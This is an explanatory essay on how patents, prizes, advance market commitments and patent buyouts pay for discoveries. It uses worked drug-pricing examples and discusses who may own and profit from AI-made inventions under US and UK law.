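# Prizes, Patents and the Gains from AI-Made Discoveries

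## How can society pay for discoveries?

Society can pay for discoveries with patents, inducement prizes, advance market commitments and patent buyouts. Patents are by far the most familiar. Governments and charities have used the other three more sparingly, and economists have long argued about when each one works. The argument matters more now that AI systems produce discoveries in large numbers, because the strongest systems belong to a few AI developers, the companies that build and run them. The rules for paying these companies affect how much discovery they attempt and who gets to use what they find.

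### Why markets underfund knowledge

A discovery can take years and a great deal of money to make, but it costs almost nothing to share. When a chemist reads the formula of a new drug, it remains just as useful to everyone else, and economists call such a good non-rival. A good is non-excludable if its owner cannot easily keep other people from using it. In *Innovation inducement prizes*, a review of the research on prizes, Williams explains that ideas are always non-rival and often non-excludable. A good with both properties is a public good, and competitive markets tend to supply too little of it.

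The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that if sending a piece of information to one more person costs nothing, its efficient price is zero, since any higher price turns away someone who could have used it at no cost to anyone. But a price of zero doesn't pay for the research. Private enterprise gets around this by turning inventions into property. Arrow pointed out that the better this works for the inventor, the more the information is underused.

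An inventor cannot simply sell the knowledge on an open market, because the first buyer can reproduce it for next to nothing and resell it. Buyers also cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. Legal protection helps only in part, since using an idea in production tends to reveal it and employees take it with them when they change jobs.

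Arrow gives the example of a metal found, after elaborate tests, to resist high heat. The law might make everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance pay the discoverer. But a second inventor who hears of the result and starts testing chemically related metals is also using the discovery, and a patent law that charged for this would have to be impossibly intricate. Arrow therefore expected markets to reward basic research least, because its output is used only in other research.

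Research can also fail, and investors who cannot insure against failure will put too little money into it. Insurance is a poor remedy because a company insured against every failed project would have much less reason to succeed. Large firms can spread the risk over many small projects, but Arrow thought this an imperfect solution. He concluded that an efficient amount of research would need money from the government or some other body that does not judge its spending by profit and loss.

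Copying an invention can still be expensive. *Patent Buyouts* (Kremer 1998) cites a 1981 study of patented innovations, which found that imitating one cost, on average, two-thirds as much as inventing it. Imitators probably spent some of that money finding ways around the patents, which Kremer regards as waste. Even so, an imitator who saves a third of the cost and already knows that the invention works can undercut the company that took the original risk. A company that fears this may prefer a trade secret, which is valuable knowledge that its owner protects by not disclosing it. Secrecy can earn a return, but it keeps the knowledge from everyone who might have used it better or built on it.

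### Paying for attempts and paying for results

Governments can pay for discoveries through what economists call "push" and "pull" funding. Push funding, such as research grants, contracts and tax credits, comes before the work and pays for attempts whether or not they succeed. Pull funding comes afterward and pays only for results. The US federal government spends roughly $150 billion a year on research and development through a mix of both, according to *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026).

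In a frictionless world, it would make no difference whether a funder paid researchers up front or on success. Ouellette (2014) illustrates this in *Innovation Law Beyond IP* with a project that has a 1-in-10 chance of success and an expected cost $1 higher than its expected return. A funder can close the gap with a $1 grant now or a $10 prize on success, and a researcher who cares only about the average outcome will accept either.

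A distant, uncertain reward may motivate researchers less than a smaller sum today, and a firm without patient investors cannot wait years for its money. Grants pay up front, but Kremer points out that a funder who pays for inputs has trouble stopping recipients from taking it easy or pursuing questions that interest only other scientists.

Paying for results also requires a target that both the funder and the researchers can check. Clancy and colleagues observe that "improve pandemic preparedness" is good enough for a grant. A prize needs a target more like their other example, a universal vaccine that is at least 75% effective against two genera of coronavirus. If the target is vaguer, the funder could declare after the work is done that it fell short, and researchers who foresee this will put in less effort.

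### The four mechanisms

All four mechanisms reward results.

A patent is a temporary legal right to stop others from using an invention. The government grants it in exchange for publication of the invention. Eli Whitney, for instance, held a patent on the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibres from their seeds. The holder makes money by charging more than the product costs to make, rather than receiving money from the government.

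An inducement prize is a payment that a sponsor promises to whoever meets a stated goal. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a reusable spacecraft to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks, and a team won it in 2004.

An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to subsidise purchases of a product that does not yet exist, if it meets a set standard and users want it. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation launched a $1.5 billion AMC for pneumococcal vaccines in poor countries. In an example from Williams, a poor country pays $1 per treatment and the sponsors add $15, up to a fixed number of treatments. In return, the developer caps its later price or licenses other manufacturers. If no country wants the product, the sponsors pay nothing. Kremer and Williams (2010), in *Incentivizing Innovation*, present this market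 test as an improvement on prizes like the Ansari, which typically rewarded demonstrations rather than products usable at scale.

In a patent buyout, a government or other funder buys a patent and then lets everyone use the invention. France did this in 1839 with the daguerreotype, an early form of photography, paying pensions to its inventor and his partner.

### Who pays the inventor, and who may use the result

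In *Innovation Policy Pluralism* (2019), the legal scholars Daniel Hemel and Lisa Larrimore Ouellette argue that each of these four ways to pay for discoveries combines two things that a government can choose separately. They call the first the innovation incentive, which is the payment to the producer of the knowledge. They call the second the allocation mechanism, which sets the terms on which other people may use the knowledge. A patent ties the two together because the inventor gets paid only by charging for access.

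A government can also separate how inventors are paid from who may use their inventions. Kevin Collins, reviewing the article for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, gives the example of a government that buys each new patent at its market price and then makes the invention free to all. The inventor's pay still depends on what consumers would have spent, as under a patent, but the public gets the open access usually associated with prizes and grants. The reverse happens when a laboratory funded by public grants patents its results, since taxpayers fund the work and the laboratory still restricts its use.

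| Mechanism | Where the inventor's money comes from | Who may use the result |
|---|---|---|
| Patent | Users, through a price above cost | Whoever pays the holder's price, until the patent expires |
| Inducement prize | The sponsor | Everyone, if the terms require it; otherwise the winner may also hold a patent |
| Advance market commitment | The sponsor's subsidy, plus a low price from buyers | Buyers at the agreed price; other manufacturers only under licence |
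| Patent buyout | The government or other funder | Everyone |

Williams describes the prizes that US agencies actually discuss as a supplement to the patent system, so a winner can take the money and also keep exclusive rights. By contrast, *Patents, Prizes, and Property* (Sichelman, 2017) sets out, and then questions, the traditional view, under which the winner takes the money and the invention goes into the public domain. Whether a prize widens access therefore depends on its terms, especially on whether an open licence condition requires the winner to let everyone use the result.

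It also matters who pays. Under a patent, the users of the product pay, while all taxpayers pay for a prize funded from general revenue. Hemel and Ouellette (2013), in *Beyond the Patents-Prizes Debate*, do not think patents and prizes have to differ in this way. A government could fund a prize from a sales tax on the winning product. Sichelman notes that if the tax raised the price as much as a patent would have, it would shut out the same customers. So a prize makes a product cheap only if people other than its buyers pay for the prize.

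### A worked example

Some simple numbers make the trade-off concrete. Suppose a company can develop a new drug for $1.0 billion and then supply it for $20 per user. Demand is

Q = 100 − P,

where P is the price in dollars and Q is the number of users in millions. The keenest user would pay almost $100, and each dollar off the price brings in another million people. All totals are present values over the life of the patent, meaning that they convert future sums into today's money.

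If the price equals the unit cost of $20, 80 million people use the drug. Their gains range from $80 for the keenest user to nothing for the least keen, with an average of $40, so together they gain 80 million × $40 = $3.2 billion. This is the drug's social value, its total benefit to everyone before subtracting the development cost.

If the company has a patent, its profit before development cost, in millions of dollars, is (P − 20) × (100 − P), which is highest at a price of $60. Raising the price by another dollar would bring in $40 million from the 40 million remaining customers but lose a million customers who each bring $40 of profit, so the company gains nothing by changing the price. It earns 40 million × $40 = $1.6 billion. This is the drug's private value, the profit an invention earns its owner. Its customers gain $20 each on average, or $0.8 billion in total.

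The remaining $0.8 billion of the original $3.2 billion is lost. It would have gone to the 40 million people who would pay more than the $20 cost but not $60. Economists call this the deadweight loss from pricing above cost. Kremer's example from the 1990s was the HIV drug AZT, whose monopoly price kept it from pregnant women in developing countries who could have used it to protect their children from infection.

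| | Price at cost ($20) | Patent price ($60) |
|---|---|---|
| People served | 80 million | 40 million |
| Gain to users | $3.2 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Company's profit before development cost | $0 | $1.6 billion |
| Deadweight loss | $0 | $0.8 billion |

The left-hand column shows the larger gain, but society gets it only if someone pays for the research. If rivals could copy the drug on its first day, competition would push the price down to $20 and the company would lose its entire $1.0 billion. Foreseeing this, the company would never begin, and society would get nothing. With a patent, society gains $1.4 billion after development costs, of which the company keeps $0.6 billion. This is $0.8 billion less than the $2.2 billion that was available.

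Separating pay from use could close that gap. If a funder paid the company $1.6 billion and let anyone make the drug, the company would do as well as under the patent, and 80 million people would get the drug. The only remaining deadweight loss would be from the extra taxes. But a funder rarely knows the demand curve or the development cost beforehand, and much of the theory of prizes and patents concerns this lack of information.

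Patents can also fail to produce a drug that is worth having. If the development cost rose to $2.0 billion, the drug's social value would still be well above it, but a patent worth $1.6 billion would no longer cover it and the company would drop the project. Arrow tentatively suggested that this bias is greatest for major inventions. In his model, the inventor of a modest cost saving can collect the whole benefit that society actually realises, whereas a radical invention lowers prices and so leaves part of the benefit with consumers.

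The numbers are invented but close to real ones. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) estimates a median cost of $708 million and a mean of $1.31 billion for 38 drugs that US regulators approved in 2019. Median direct spending was only $150 million. Most of the difference is the cost of other drugs that failed, which any payment for results has to cover.

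The drop from $60 to $20, about two-thirds, is also plausible for a drug that loses its protection. The US health department's *Analysis of New Generic Markets* (ASPE, 2025) found that, in Medicare data, prices fell by about 20% in markets with around three generic competitors and by 70% to 80% in markets with ten or more. An earlier analysis by the FDA, the US drug regulator, found a steeper fall of more than 95% with six or more competitors.

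In the example, the discovery's social value is twice its private value, the same ratio that Kremer adopts as a conservative average for patents. For drugs, Kremer got a ratio of 2.7 to one from a rough calculation based on US incomes. The deadweight loss from the patent is higher in the example than in Kremer's calculation, at a third of the combined gains to the company and users rather than a quarter. The loss would be smaller still if the company could charge poorer customers less. The example also leaves out any help the discovery gives to other researchers, which Kremer believes is usually substantial.

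### The scale of AI discovery in late 2026

The supply of discoveries that someone might have to pay for has grown very quickly. On 6 October 2026, the AI developer OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong (December 2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year. Much of this work is basic research, which Arrow expected markets to reward least.

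## Who owns and profits from AI-made discoveries today?

Under US and British law, an AI system cannot be the inventor on a patent. A company that uses one to make a discovery can patent it only if a person came up with the invention in the sense patent law requires. If nobody did, the discovery may belong to no one. The company then has to choose between publishing it, which lets others use it, and keeping it as a trade secret.

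### The human-inventor rule

The rule comes from test cases that Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, brought in several countries. He applied for patents on a food container and an emergency light, and named his AI system DABUS as the sole inventor of both. The US patent office (USPTO) refused because "a machine does not qualify as an inventor", as quoted in Justia's *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, upheld the refusal in 2022. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and the judges saw "no ambiguity" that this means a human being, according to Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries* (2022). They did not decide what happens when a person invents something with an AI system's help.

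The UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Thaler in December 2023. He had also argued that he owned whatever DABUS invented because he owned DABUS, much as a farmer owns the calf of his cow. The judges rejected this argument because, according to the press summary of *Thaler (Appellant) v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks (Respondent)* (2023), that principle applies to tangible property and an invention isn't tangible. So an AI developer in Britain gets no right to a patent merely by owning the machine that made the discovery.

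The judges added that they were interpreting a 1977 statute, not deciding whether machine-made inventions should be patentable. Thaler's lawyer, Ryan Abbott, said in Law360's *AI Can't Be Patent Inventor, Top UK Court Rules* that it was now up to Parliament to change the law. South Africa did grant Thaler a patent, but its patent office does not examine the substance of applications, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2022) notes.

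Thaler insisted throughout that he had not invented anything himself. But a company that wants a patent will name an employee as the inventor, so most disputes will be about what that employee did.

### What a person has to contribute

In US law, the inventor is the person who conceived the invention. Courts define conception as the formation in the inventor's mind of "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could make the invention work without extensive research, so a goal or a research plan is not enough.

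A prompt to an AI system usually fails this test. *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026), an article on the patent-law news site IPWatchdog, gives the example of an engineer who asks a system to "propose a mechanism that resists rotation during installation". The engineer has described a problem but doesn't yet have a solution. Choosing from the system's suggestions can count for more, if the engineer can explain why one design works and the others don't. But companies tend to throw away the rejected designs, which would have been the best evidence of that judgement.

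Lawyers at Nixon Peabody make a similar distinction in advice that appears in 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026). A researcher who gives an AI system the genetic data of particular cancer patients and tells it to find genes that meet set conditions seems to be using it as a tool. If the researcher instead asks for every possible treatment in the data, they would need to show some creative selection or testing afterwards.

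The US patent office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025) replaced its guidance from February 2024. The office now regards AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or research databases, that can "provide services and generate ideas" without becoming inventors. The 2024 guidance applied the test for joint inventors, under which each person must make a significant contribution, to people working with AI. The office now uses that test only when more than one person is involved. For a researcher working alone with an AI system, it asks whether the researcher conceived the invention.

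On paper this test is harder to meet, because a person can contribute significantly without ever having the complete idea. But the office presumes that an application names the right inventors, so an examiner has little reason to look into how much the AI system did, and any dispute over that would come later in court.

The guidance is for patent examiners and doesn't bind courts, which interpret the Patent Act for themselves. A new administration could also withdraw it, just as this one withdrew the previous guidance. As of mid-November 2026, courts had not yet ruled on the approach of treating AI as a tool, according to 商傳媒.

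Sterne Kessler, a US patent law firm, summarises the criticism in a summer 2026 law review article that the patent office merges two questions: who conceived an invention, and who may legally be its inventor. Ruling out the AI system answers only the second. One of the article's examples is the antibiotic DN1. An AI system generated 30 million candidate compounds, filtering and selection reduced them to 22, and scientists made and tested these and found one with strong activity. Under older cases, a person who merely confirms that somebody else's molecule works is not its inventor. But nobody else had thought of this molecule, and other cases suggest that identifying the active structure can then be enough. The scientists may well have a valid claim to DN1, but this would be much less clear if the AI system had also run the tests and chosen the compound.

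### How one claim could sink a whole patent

A patent contains a numbered list of claims, each defining something that others may not make, use or sell without permission. Because of a recent ruling about railings, some lawyers worry that a single claim to an AI-made invention could invalidate all the others.

Fortress Iron, a US company, held two patents on cable railing panels. Two people at a Chinese firm that handled its quality control had suggested changes to the design, but Fortress did not name either of them on the patents. After suing a competitor, Digger Specialties, Fortress conceded that both were joint inventors. It found one and added him, but could not find the other, Hua-Ping Huang, who had left his employer years earlier.

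US law lets a court correct a patent's list of inventors only after everyone concerned has had notice and a chance to be heard. Fortress Iron could give neither to Huang, an omitted coinventor. The Federal Circuit therefore held both patents invalid in April 2026, even though they named some of the true inventors (IPWatchdog, *Federal Circuit Upholds District Court's View That Omission of Coinventor Invalidates Patent*, 2026). Fortress Iron petitioned for a rehearing on 4 May 2026.

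The same problem might arise with AI. Suppose a drug patent has 20 claims. A chemist conceived the molecules in 19 of them, and an AI system alone came up with the molecule in the twentieth. A person who helps to conceive even one claim is a joint inventor, and the patent has to name every joint inventor. If the AI system counts as one, the list is incomplete. Fortress could have hoped to find Huang, but after *Thaler* nobody can add an AI system to the list. On this argument, the twentieth claim is a "poison pill" that makes the chemist's 19 claims invalid as well as itself.

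One step in the argument is weak, because if an AI system cannot be an inventor, the patent has not left one out and there is no omission to correct. Volpe Koenig, another law firm, sees the threat to many existing patents as a good reason for courts to treat AI as a tool. But calling the system a tool does not mean that a human conceived the twentieth molecule. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) considers a patent on an invention that AI conceived entirely, and finds no lawful inventor to substitute for the people named on the patent. A court might strike out only the twentieth claim of a mixed patent, but neither *Thaler* nor *Fortress Iron* settles that.

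A challenger would also have to overcome the presumption that a patent is valid, which takes clear and convincing evidence. IPWatchdog points out that if a company's records are too thin to show who conceived an invention, they may not show that the named inventor didn't conceive it either. Fortress was unusual in conceding the facts.

This comfort has limits, because AI tools can keep records of prompts and outputs. Crowell & Moring advise companies facing infringement suits to look for such evidence. Buyers and investors also have reason to care, well before any trial. Atamewan (2026) argues in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* that they should account for the uncertainty when pricing AI-assisted inventions.

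### What can be owned

A patent on a drug can cover a new molecule, a way of making it or a new use for an old one. In another of the law review's examples, an AI system searched about 24,000 FDA-approved products for a treatment for a rare form of Castleman disease, an immune disorder. It identified adalimumab, and a patient went into long-term remission on the drug after other treatments had failed. That finding couldn't support a patent on adalimumab itself, but the new use might qualify if a human conceived it. US law also protects a new drug from generic competition for about five years after approval, whether or not it has a patent, so an AI-designed molecule with no human inventor would still have some protection.

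New materials fall under the same patent rules as new molecules, but often the AI system has supplied only a prediction. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that computers can now predict millions of new crystal structures, which people must still make and measure in laboratories. A list of structures is a poor basis for a patent if nobody knows how to make or use them.

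Algorithms are harder to own because the US Supreme Court does not allow patents on abstract ideas. In *Alice* (2014), it held that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer doesn't make it patentable. John Squires, the director of the patent office, wants courts to read that decision narrowly (Patently-O, 2025). The Supreme Court has shown little interest in revisiting the matter, and on 16 November 2026 it declined to hear two more challenges over computer-related inventions (Brachmann, 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis*). An applicant still has to show exactly where the technological improvement lies.

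Copyright offers little help because it protects the code that expresses an algorithm, not the method itself, and in the United States it requires a human author. The Supreme Court left the authorship requirement in place in March 2026 when it declined to hear another of Thaler's cases, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel notes.

Nobody can patent a theorem. In *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a process for curing rubber that relied on a well-known equation, but the equation remained free for anyone to use. OpenAI likewise cannot charge mathematicians for using the results it posted in October 2026. It might be able to patent practical applications of those results, but only if a person conceived the applications.

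The table assumes that there is a human inventor. The last column is my-free shorthand for how well secrecy works as a substitute.

| Discovery | What a US patent can cover | Can the owner sell it and keep it secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Drug molecule | The molecule, a way of making it, a use for it | Rarely, since chemists can identify what is in a pill |
| Material | The material, a way of making it, a use for it | Sometimes, if the manufacturing process is hard to work out |
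| Algorithm | A specific technical application | Often, since it can run on the owner's own servers |
| Theorem | Only a practical process that uses it | The owner can use it privately, but can't sell the proof without showing it |

### Why a company may keep the result secret

A patent application makes the invention public, so competitors can use it for free if the patent later turns out to be invalid. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warns that an invention no human conceived may enter the public domain this way. Sterne Kessler expects the uncertainty to lead companies to rely on trade secrets wherever commercially feasible.

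Keeping a discovery secret can cost the public a lot. Suppose an AI system finds a catalyst that cuts the cost of making a chemical by $10 a tonne, and the world makes 100 million tonnes a year. A manufacturer with 5% of the market keeps the catalyst secret and saves $50 million a year. If it had patented the catalyst, it could have licensed it to every other manufacturer for slightly less than $10 a tonne, and total production costs would have fallen by $1 billion a year. If market shares stay the same, secrecy wastes the other $950 million a year.

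Under the patent, the manufacturer would at first have collected most of the $1 billion. But a US patent normally expires 20 years after the application, after which anyone could use the catalyst for free. A trade secret has no expiry date, and each new licensee makes a leak more likely.

Trade secrets don't always last. The law does not stop a competitor from making the same discovery independently, and that becomes more likely when several AI developers run similar systems. The public then benefits sooner, but the competitors have paid for the same research twice. The Nixon Peabody lawyers also warn that companies that use public AI tools may weaken their legal claim to a secret.

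The law review article proposes that Congress replace "individual" in the Patent Act with "inventive entity", drop the inventor's oath and let any owner of an invention apply for a patent, so that these inventions are brought into the open. The article rejects a simpler fix, which would stop courts from invalidating patents over AI's role, because that fix would tempt people to exaggerate their own contributions. The main proposal would probably lead to more disclosure. It would also give the companies with the most productive AI systems much more to patent.

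### Who gets the money

An AI developer can run its own system and keep the discoveries, or sell access and let customers make them. Standard contracts have given customers any rights the developer has in the output. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use, for example, assigned to the user all of OpenAI's rights in the output, "if any". The qualifier matters because a company can't transfer a patent right that the law never created.

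In January 2026 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the company might want a larger share, writing that "licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created". Under outcome-based pricing, customers pay for what the AI system achieves rather than for how much they use it. Some readers took this to mean that OpenAI would claim part of its users' discoveries. The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries* reports that Kevin Weil, who worked on science at the company, denied this. Weil said that large organisations had expressed interest in such partnerships, but that OpenAI was not doing them at the time and that any future deal would be a bespoke agreement that would not affect individual users.

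On 3 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI might cover a drug company's AI costs and "get some royalty" on the drug company's discoveries, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). He said that no such partnerships existed yet.

In *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, Albergotti (2026) compared the proposal to giving Stephen King free word-processing software in return for a share of his next book. Albergotti wrote that AI-designed drugs did better than others in early safety trials but were no more likely to win approval, and that the trials were the bottleneck. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that, across science, the cost of showing that a candidate discovery works stays high even as the cost of producing another hypothesis falls toward zero. They cite an estimate of $2.6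 billion to bring a new drug to market, and a long-run trend in which the cost doubles about every nine years.

Altman answered that discovery at the frontier would need so much capital that OpenAI might think of itself as an investor. That could make sense even if Albergotti is right about trials, but the royalty would depend on what the AI system improves. The drug in the earlier example earned $1.6 billion before its development cost of $1.0 billion. If AI saves $50 million of early laboratory work, the drug company would give up at most $50 million, or about 3% of the $1.6 billion. If AI doubles the share of candidates that succeed, the cost of each successful drug roughly halves, because most of that cost comes from failures. The company could then give up as much as $500 million, or 31%. Competition among AI developers would push the royalty below these maximums in both cases.

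Drug companies have already agreed to pay royalties when the AI company designs the drugs itself. In January 2024 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind, announced deals with Eli Lilly and Novartis. The two drug companies paid $82.5 million up front and promised up to $2.9 billion more if Isomorphic meets milestones, plus royalties on sales. Most of that money depends on success, so Isomorphic shares the risk that its drugs will fail in trials.

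An AI developer can collect royalties through a contract with a drug company, without owning a patent. But the company needs some protection from copying, or there will be little profit to share. As an AI system does more of the inventing, its developer has a stronger case for a large royalty, but the patent protecting the profits that royalty would come from becomes weaker.

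## When does theory favour a prize over a patent?

A prize can pay for a discovery that nobody can patent, because the sponsor pays for the result regardless of who conceived it. When a company could receive either, the choice depends mostly on what the funder knows. A prize is usually better if the funder has a good idea of what an invention is worth and what it will cost. If only the inventor knows this, a patent may be better, because the inventor then risks its own money on its own information.

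Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, start from a case in which everyone knows the cost and value of every project. The government should then choose the projects with the largest net benefit and pay for them on delivery from general taxation. A patent works like a tax on only the buyers of a single product, which economists generally expect to do more damage than a broad tax. The case for patents therefore depends on the government lacking some information about the projects.

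### Prizes that are too small or too large

The drug from the earlier example costs $1.0 billion to develop and is worth $3.2 billion to society if everyone can buy it for the $20 it costs to supply. Under a patent, the price is $60 and society's net gain is $1.4 billion. If a government instead pays a $1.0 billion prize and lets anyone make the drug, the net gain is $2.2 billion. The taxes that fund the prize also do some harm, for instance by discouraging work. If each tax dollar costs society an extra 30 cents, the net gain from the prize falls to $1.9 billion, still $0.5 billion more than under the patent.

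But suppose the government has misjudged the cost, and the drug takes $1.2 billion to develop. No company will spend $1.2 billion to win a $1.0 billion prize, so society gets nothing. A company that expected a patent worth $1.6 billion would have gone ahead, and society's net gain would have been $1.2 billion.

The government could offer more to be safe. The table shows society's net gain in billions of dollars, after the extra cost of taxes.

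| | Drug costs $1.0 billion | Drug costs $1.2 billion | Drug costs $2.0 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | 1.40 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Prize of $1.0 billion | 1.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Prize of $1.6 billion | 1.72 | 1.52 | 0 |
| Prize of $3.2 billion | 1.24 | 1.04 | 0.24 |

The largest prize equals the drug's full social value, $3.2 billion. A company that expects to receive it will develop the drug at any cost below that amount, so the government doesn't need to know the cost. Gallini and Scotchmer recommend a prize of this size when only one firm can do the work, because the firm's interests then match society's. But when raising taxes has a cost, such a prize can be too generous. In the table, it does worse than the patent in two of the three cases.

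### What each mechanism requires the funder to know

Gallini and Scotchmer credit Wright's *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983) with the first formal treatment of this information problem. Wright compared patents and prizes with research contracts, in which a funder hires a team to do the work. The paper describes a trade-off between "the excess burden of the patent system and its informational advantage over prizes" (quoted in Roin's *Intellectual Property versus Prizes*, 2014). The burden is the deadweight loss from high prices. The advantage is that companies choose projects using what they know about costs and demand, and lose their own money when they choose badly. Wright found that prizes are better than patents if the government's information is good enough, according to Shavell and van Ypersele's *Rewards versus Intellectual Property Rights* (2001).

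A sponsor that sets a prize has to know roughly what the result is worth, and one that signs a research contract has to pick a worthwhile project and a capable team before the work starts. A government that grants patents has to do neither, although a court may later have to decide whether a rival's product infringes. Gallini and Scotchmer point out that deciding infringement costs money only when a dispute reaches court, whereas a prize authority would have to value every invention.

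Patents still don't make full use of what companies know. Suppose one company could develop a vaccine cheaply but underestimates demand, while its rival has high costs but knows that demand is strong. Neither invests, although if they shared their information, both would see that the project was worthwhile. Gallini and Scotchmer show that simple prizes and auctions have the same weakness.

### Letting the inventor choose

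Shavell and van Ypersele model a single company that knows how much demand there would be for its invention. The government knows only how likely each level of demand is. Spending more on research raises the chance of success, but each extra dollar raises it by less. The company chooses its spending, k, to maximise

p(k) × z − k,

where p(k) is its chance of success and z is what it receives if it succeeds. Under a patent, z is the monopoly profit. Under a prize, z is the prize, and competitors then sell the product at cost.

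To get the right amount of research, the reward z should equal the invention's social value. Monopoly profit is always lower, so a company that relies on a patent always spends too little. The best fixed prize equals the average social value of the inventions the government thinks possible, so it leads companies to spend too much on weak inventions and too little on exceptional ones.

Suppose that spending k billion dollars on the drug gives a ½√k chance of success. If the reward for success is z billion dollars, the company does best to spend z²/16 billion. For a patent worth $1.6 billion, it spends $160 million and has a 20% chance of success. For a prize of $3.2 billion, it spends $640 million and has a 40% chance. Leaving taxes aside, society's average net gain is $320 million with the patent and $640 million with the prize.

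Now suppose the government is unsure what the drug is worth. It has a one-in-five chance of being worth $12.8 billion to society and is otherwise worth $0.8 billion. The average is still $3.2 billion, so the best fixed prize and its average net gain stay the same. But the patent's average net gain rises to $1.04 billion. A company that knows it has the more valuable drug expects a profit of $6.4 billion, so it spends $2.56 billion on research and has an 80% chance of success. Under the fixed prize, it would have spent only $640 million. Patents therefore do well when a few inventions are worth far more than the rest and only their inventors know which.

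Shavell and van Ypersele solve this by letting the company choose between a patent and a prize. Suppose the government offers slightly more than the least profitable invention would earn under a patent. The owner of that invention takes the prize, and everyone else keeps their patents. Since the prize pays about the same as the patent would have, the owner does about as much research as before, but now everyone can use the invention. In their model, an optional prize of the right size therefore always beats patents alone, however little the government knows.

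An optional prize may bring only a small improvement. For the drug of uncertain value, the best optional prize is $0.8 billion, which a company will accept only if the drug is the less valuable type. Society's average net gain rises from $1.04 billion to just under $1.06 billion. Companies keep their patents on the most valuable inventions, which the public would most like to have at cost. For this reason, Shavell and van Ypersele find that a compulsory prize is sometimes better than an optional one.

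An optional prize also has to be large enough for the company to accept it. In the original example, the company would turn down $1.0 billion because its patent is worth $1.6 billion. But the government no longer risks losing the drug by offering too little, since the company can keep the patent instead. Shavell and van Ypersele leave taxes out of their model and acknowledge that this makes prizes look better than they are. With a straight-line demand curve, as in the example, the deadweight loss is half the monopoly profit. Paying the company what its patent is worth therefore benefits society as long as raising each tax dollar costs society less than 50 cents on top of the dollar itself.

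The government can also wait and pay according to sales. Shavell and van Ypersele consider this the most realistic kind of prize, and it weakens the case for patents. A company has to decide on its research before it has sold anything, when it may not know much about demand either. If the government can learn as much from later sales as the company knew when it made that decision, the patent loses its informational advantage and even a compulsory prize is better. The government would have to watch for cheating, because a company might buy its own pills if the reward for each one exceeded the cost of making it.

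### Why sales figures are not enough

Weyl and Tirole (2012), in *Market Power Screens Willingness-to-Pay*, object that sales at a low price show how many people want a product but not how much they want it. In their example from the 1990s, many people used the web browser Netscape Navigator, but it sold cheaply because it offered little that its rivals didn't. The internet service AOL had fewer customers, but they valued it more and paid more for it.

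A hypothetical example shows the problem with paying a prize per user. Two computer programs would each cost $500 million to develop and nothing to copy. If both were free, the first would have 80 million users, and the keenest would pay $10 for it. The second would have 40 million, and the keenest would pay $100. With straight-line demand, the first program is worth $400 million to its users and the second $2 billion, so only the second is worth developing. The government would have to pay $12.50 per user to cover the second program's cost. At that rate the first program would earn $1 billion, so its developer would make it too. Under patents, the first program would earn at most $200 million and the second at most $1 billion, so companies would develop only the second.

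In Weyl and Tirole's model, the inventor privately knows the size of the market, how much users would pay and what the invention will cost to develop. The government sees only the quantity sold, q, and the price, p. It pays a reward that rises with

q^(1−α) × p^α,

where α measures how much market power the inventor has. If α is 0, only quantity counts, as with a prize that depends on sales, so the inventor sells at cost. If α is ½, price and quantity count equally and the inventor charges the monopoly price, as under a patent. Between these values it charges something in between.

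They prove that the best α is always below ½, so full monopoly pricing is never ideal. The drug example shows why. Cutting the price from $60 to $40 would reduce the company's earnings from $1.6 billion to $1.2 billion, but it would also reduce the deadweight loss from $0.8 billion to $0.2 billion. Some market power is usually worth having, however, because a small increase above cost turns away only people who barely wanted the product and begins to show how much the others value it. The proof of this second result assumes that a government would do more harm than good by paying the same prize for every invention.

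The best amount of market power depends on how widely inventions differ in quality and on how many projects are close to the threshold for going ahead. Weyl and Tirole expect medicines to need less market power than software, because clinical trials, together with standard ways of putting a money value on extra years of healthy life, give a fairly objective measure of a drug's value. It is often unclear how much people value new software until they have to pay for it. A government could implement their scheme by letting a company keep its profits and adding a subsidy that is larger when the price is lower.

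### Keeping the patent but not the price

A patent lets its owner keep competitors out, but it doesn't entitle the owner to a monopoly price. Roin argues that economists who compare patents with prizes have largely overlooked this. In most rich countries, national health insurance already separates what patients pay from what drug companies earn. Patients pay a small charge, and the government uses taxes to pay the company an agreed price.

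In the drug example, 80 million patients could each pay $20, and the government could add $20 per patient. The company would cover its supply costs and earn $1.6 billion. Society would be just as well off as with the $1.6 billion prize in the table, but the company would still have its patent.

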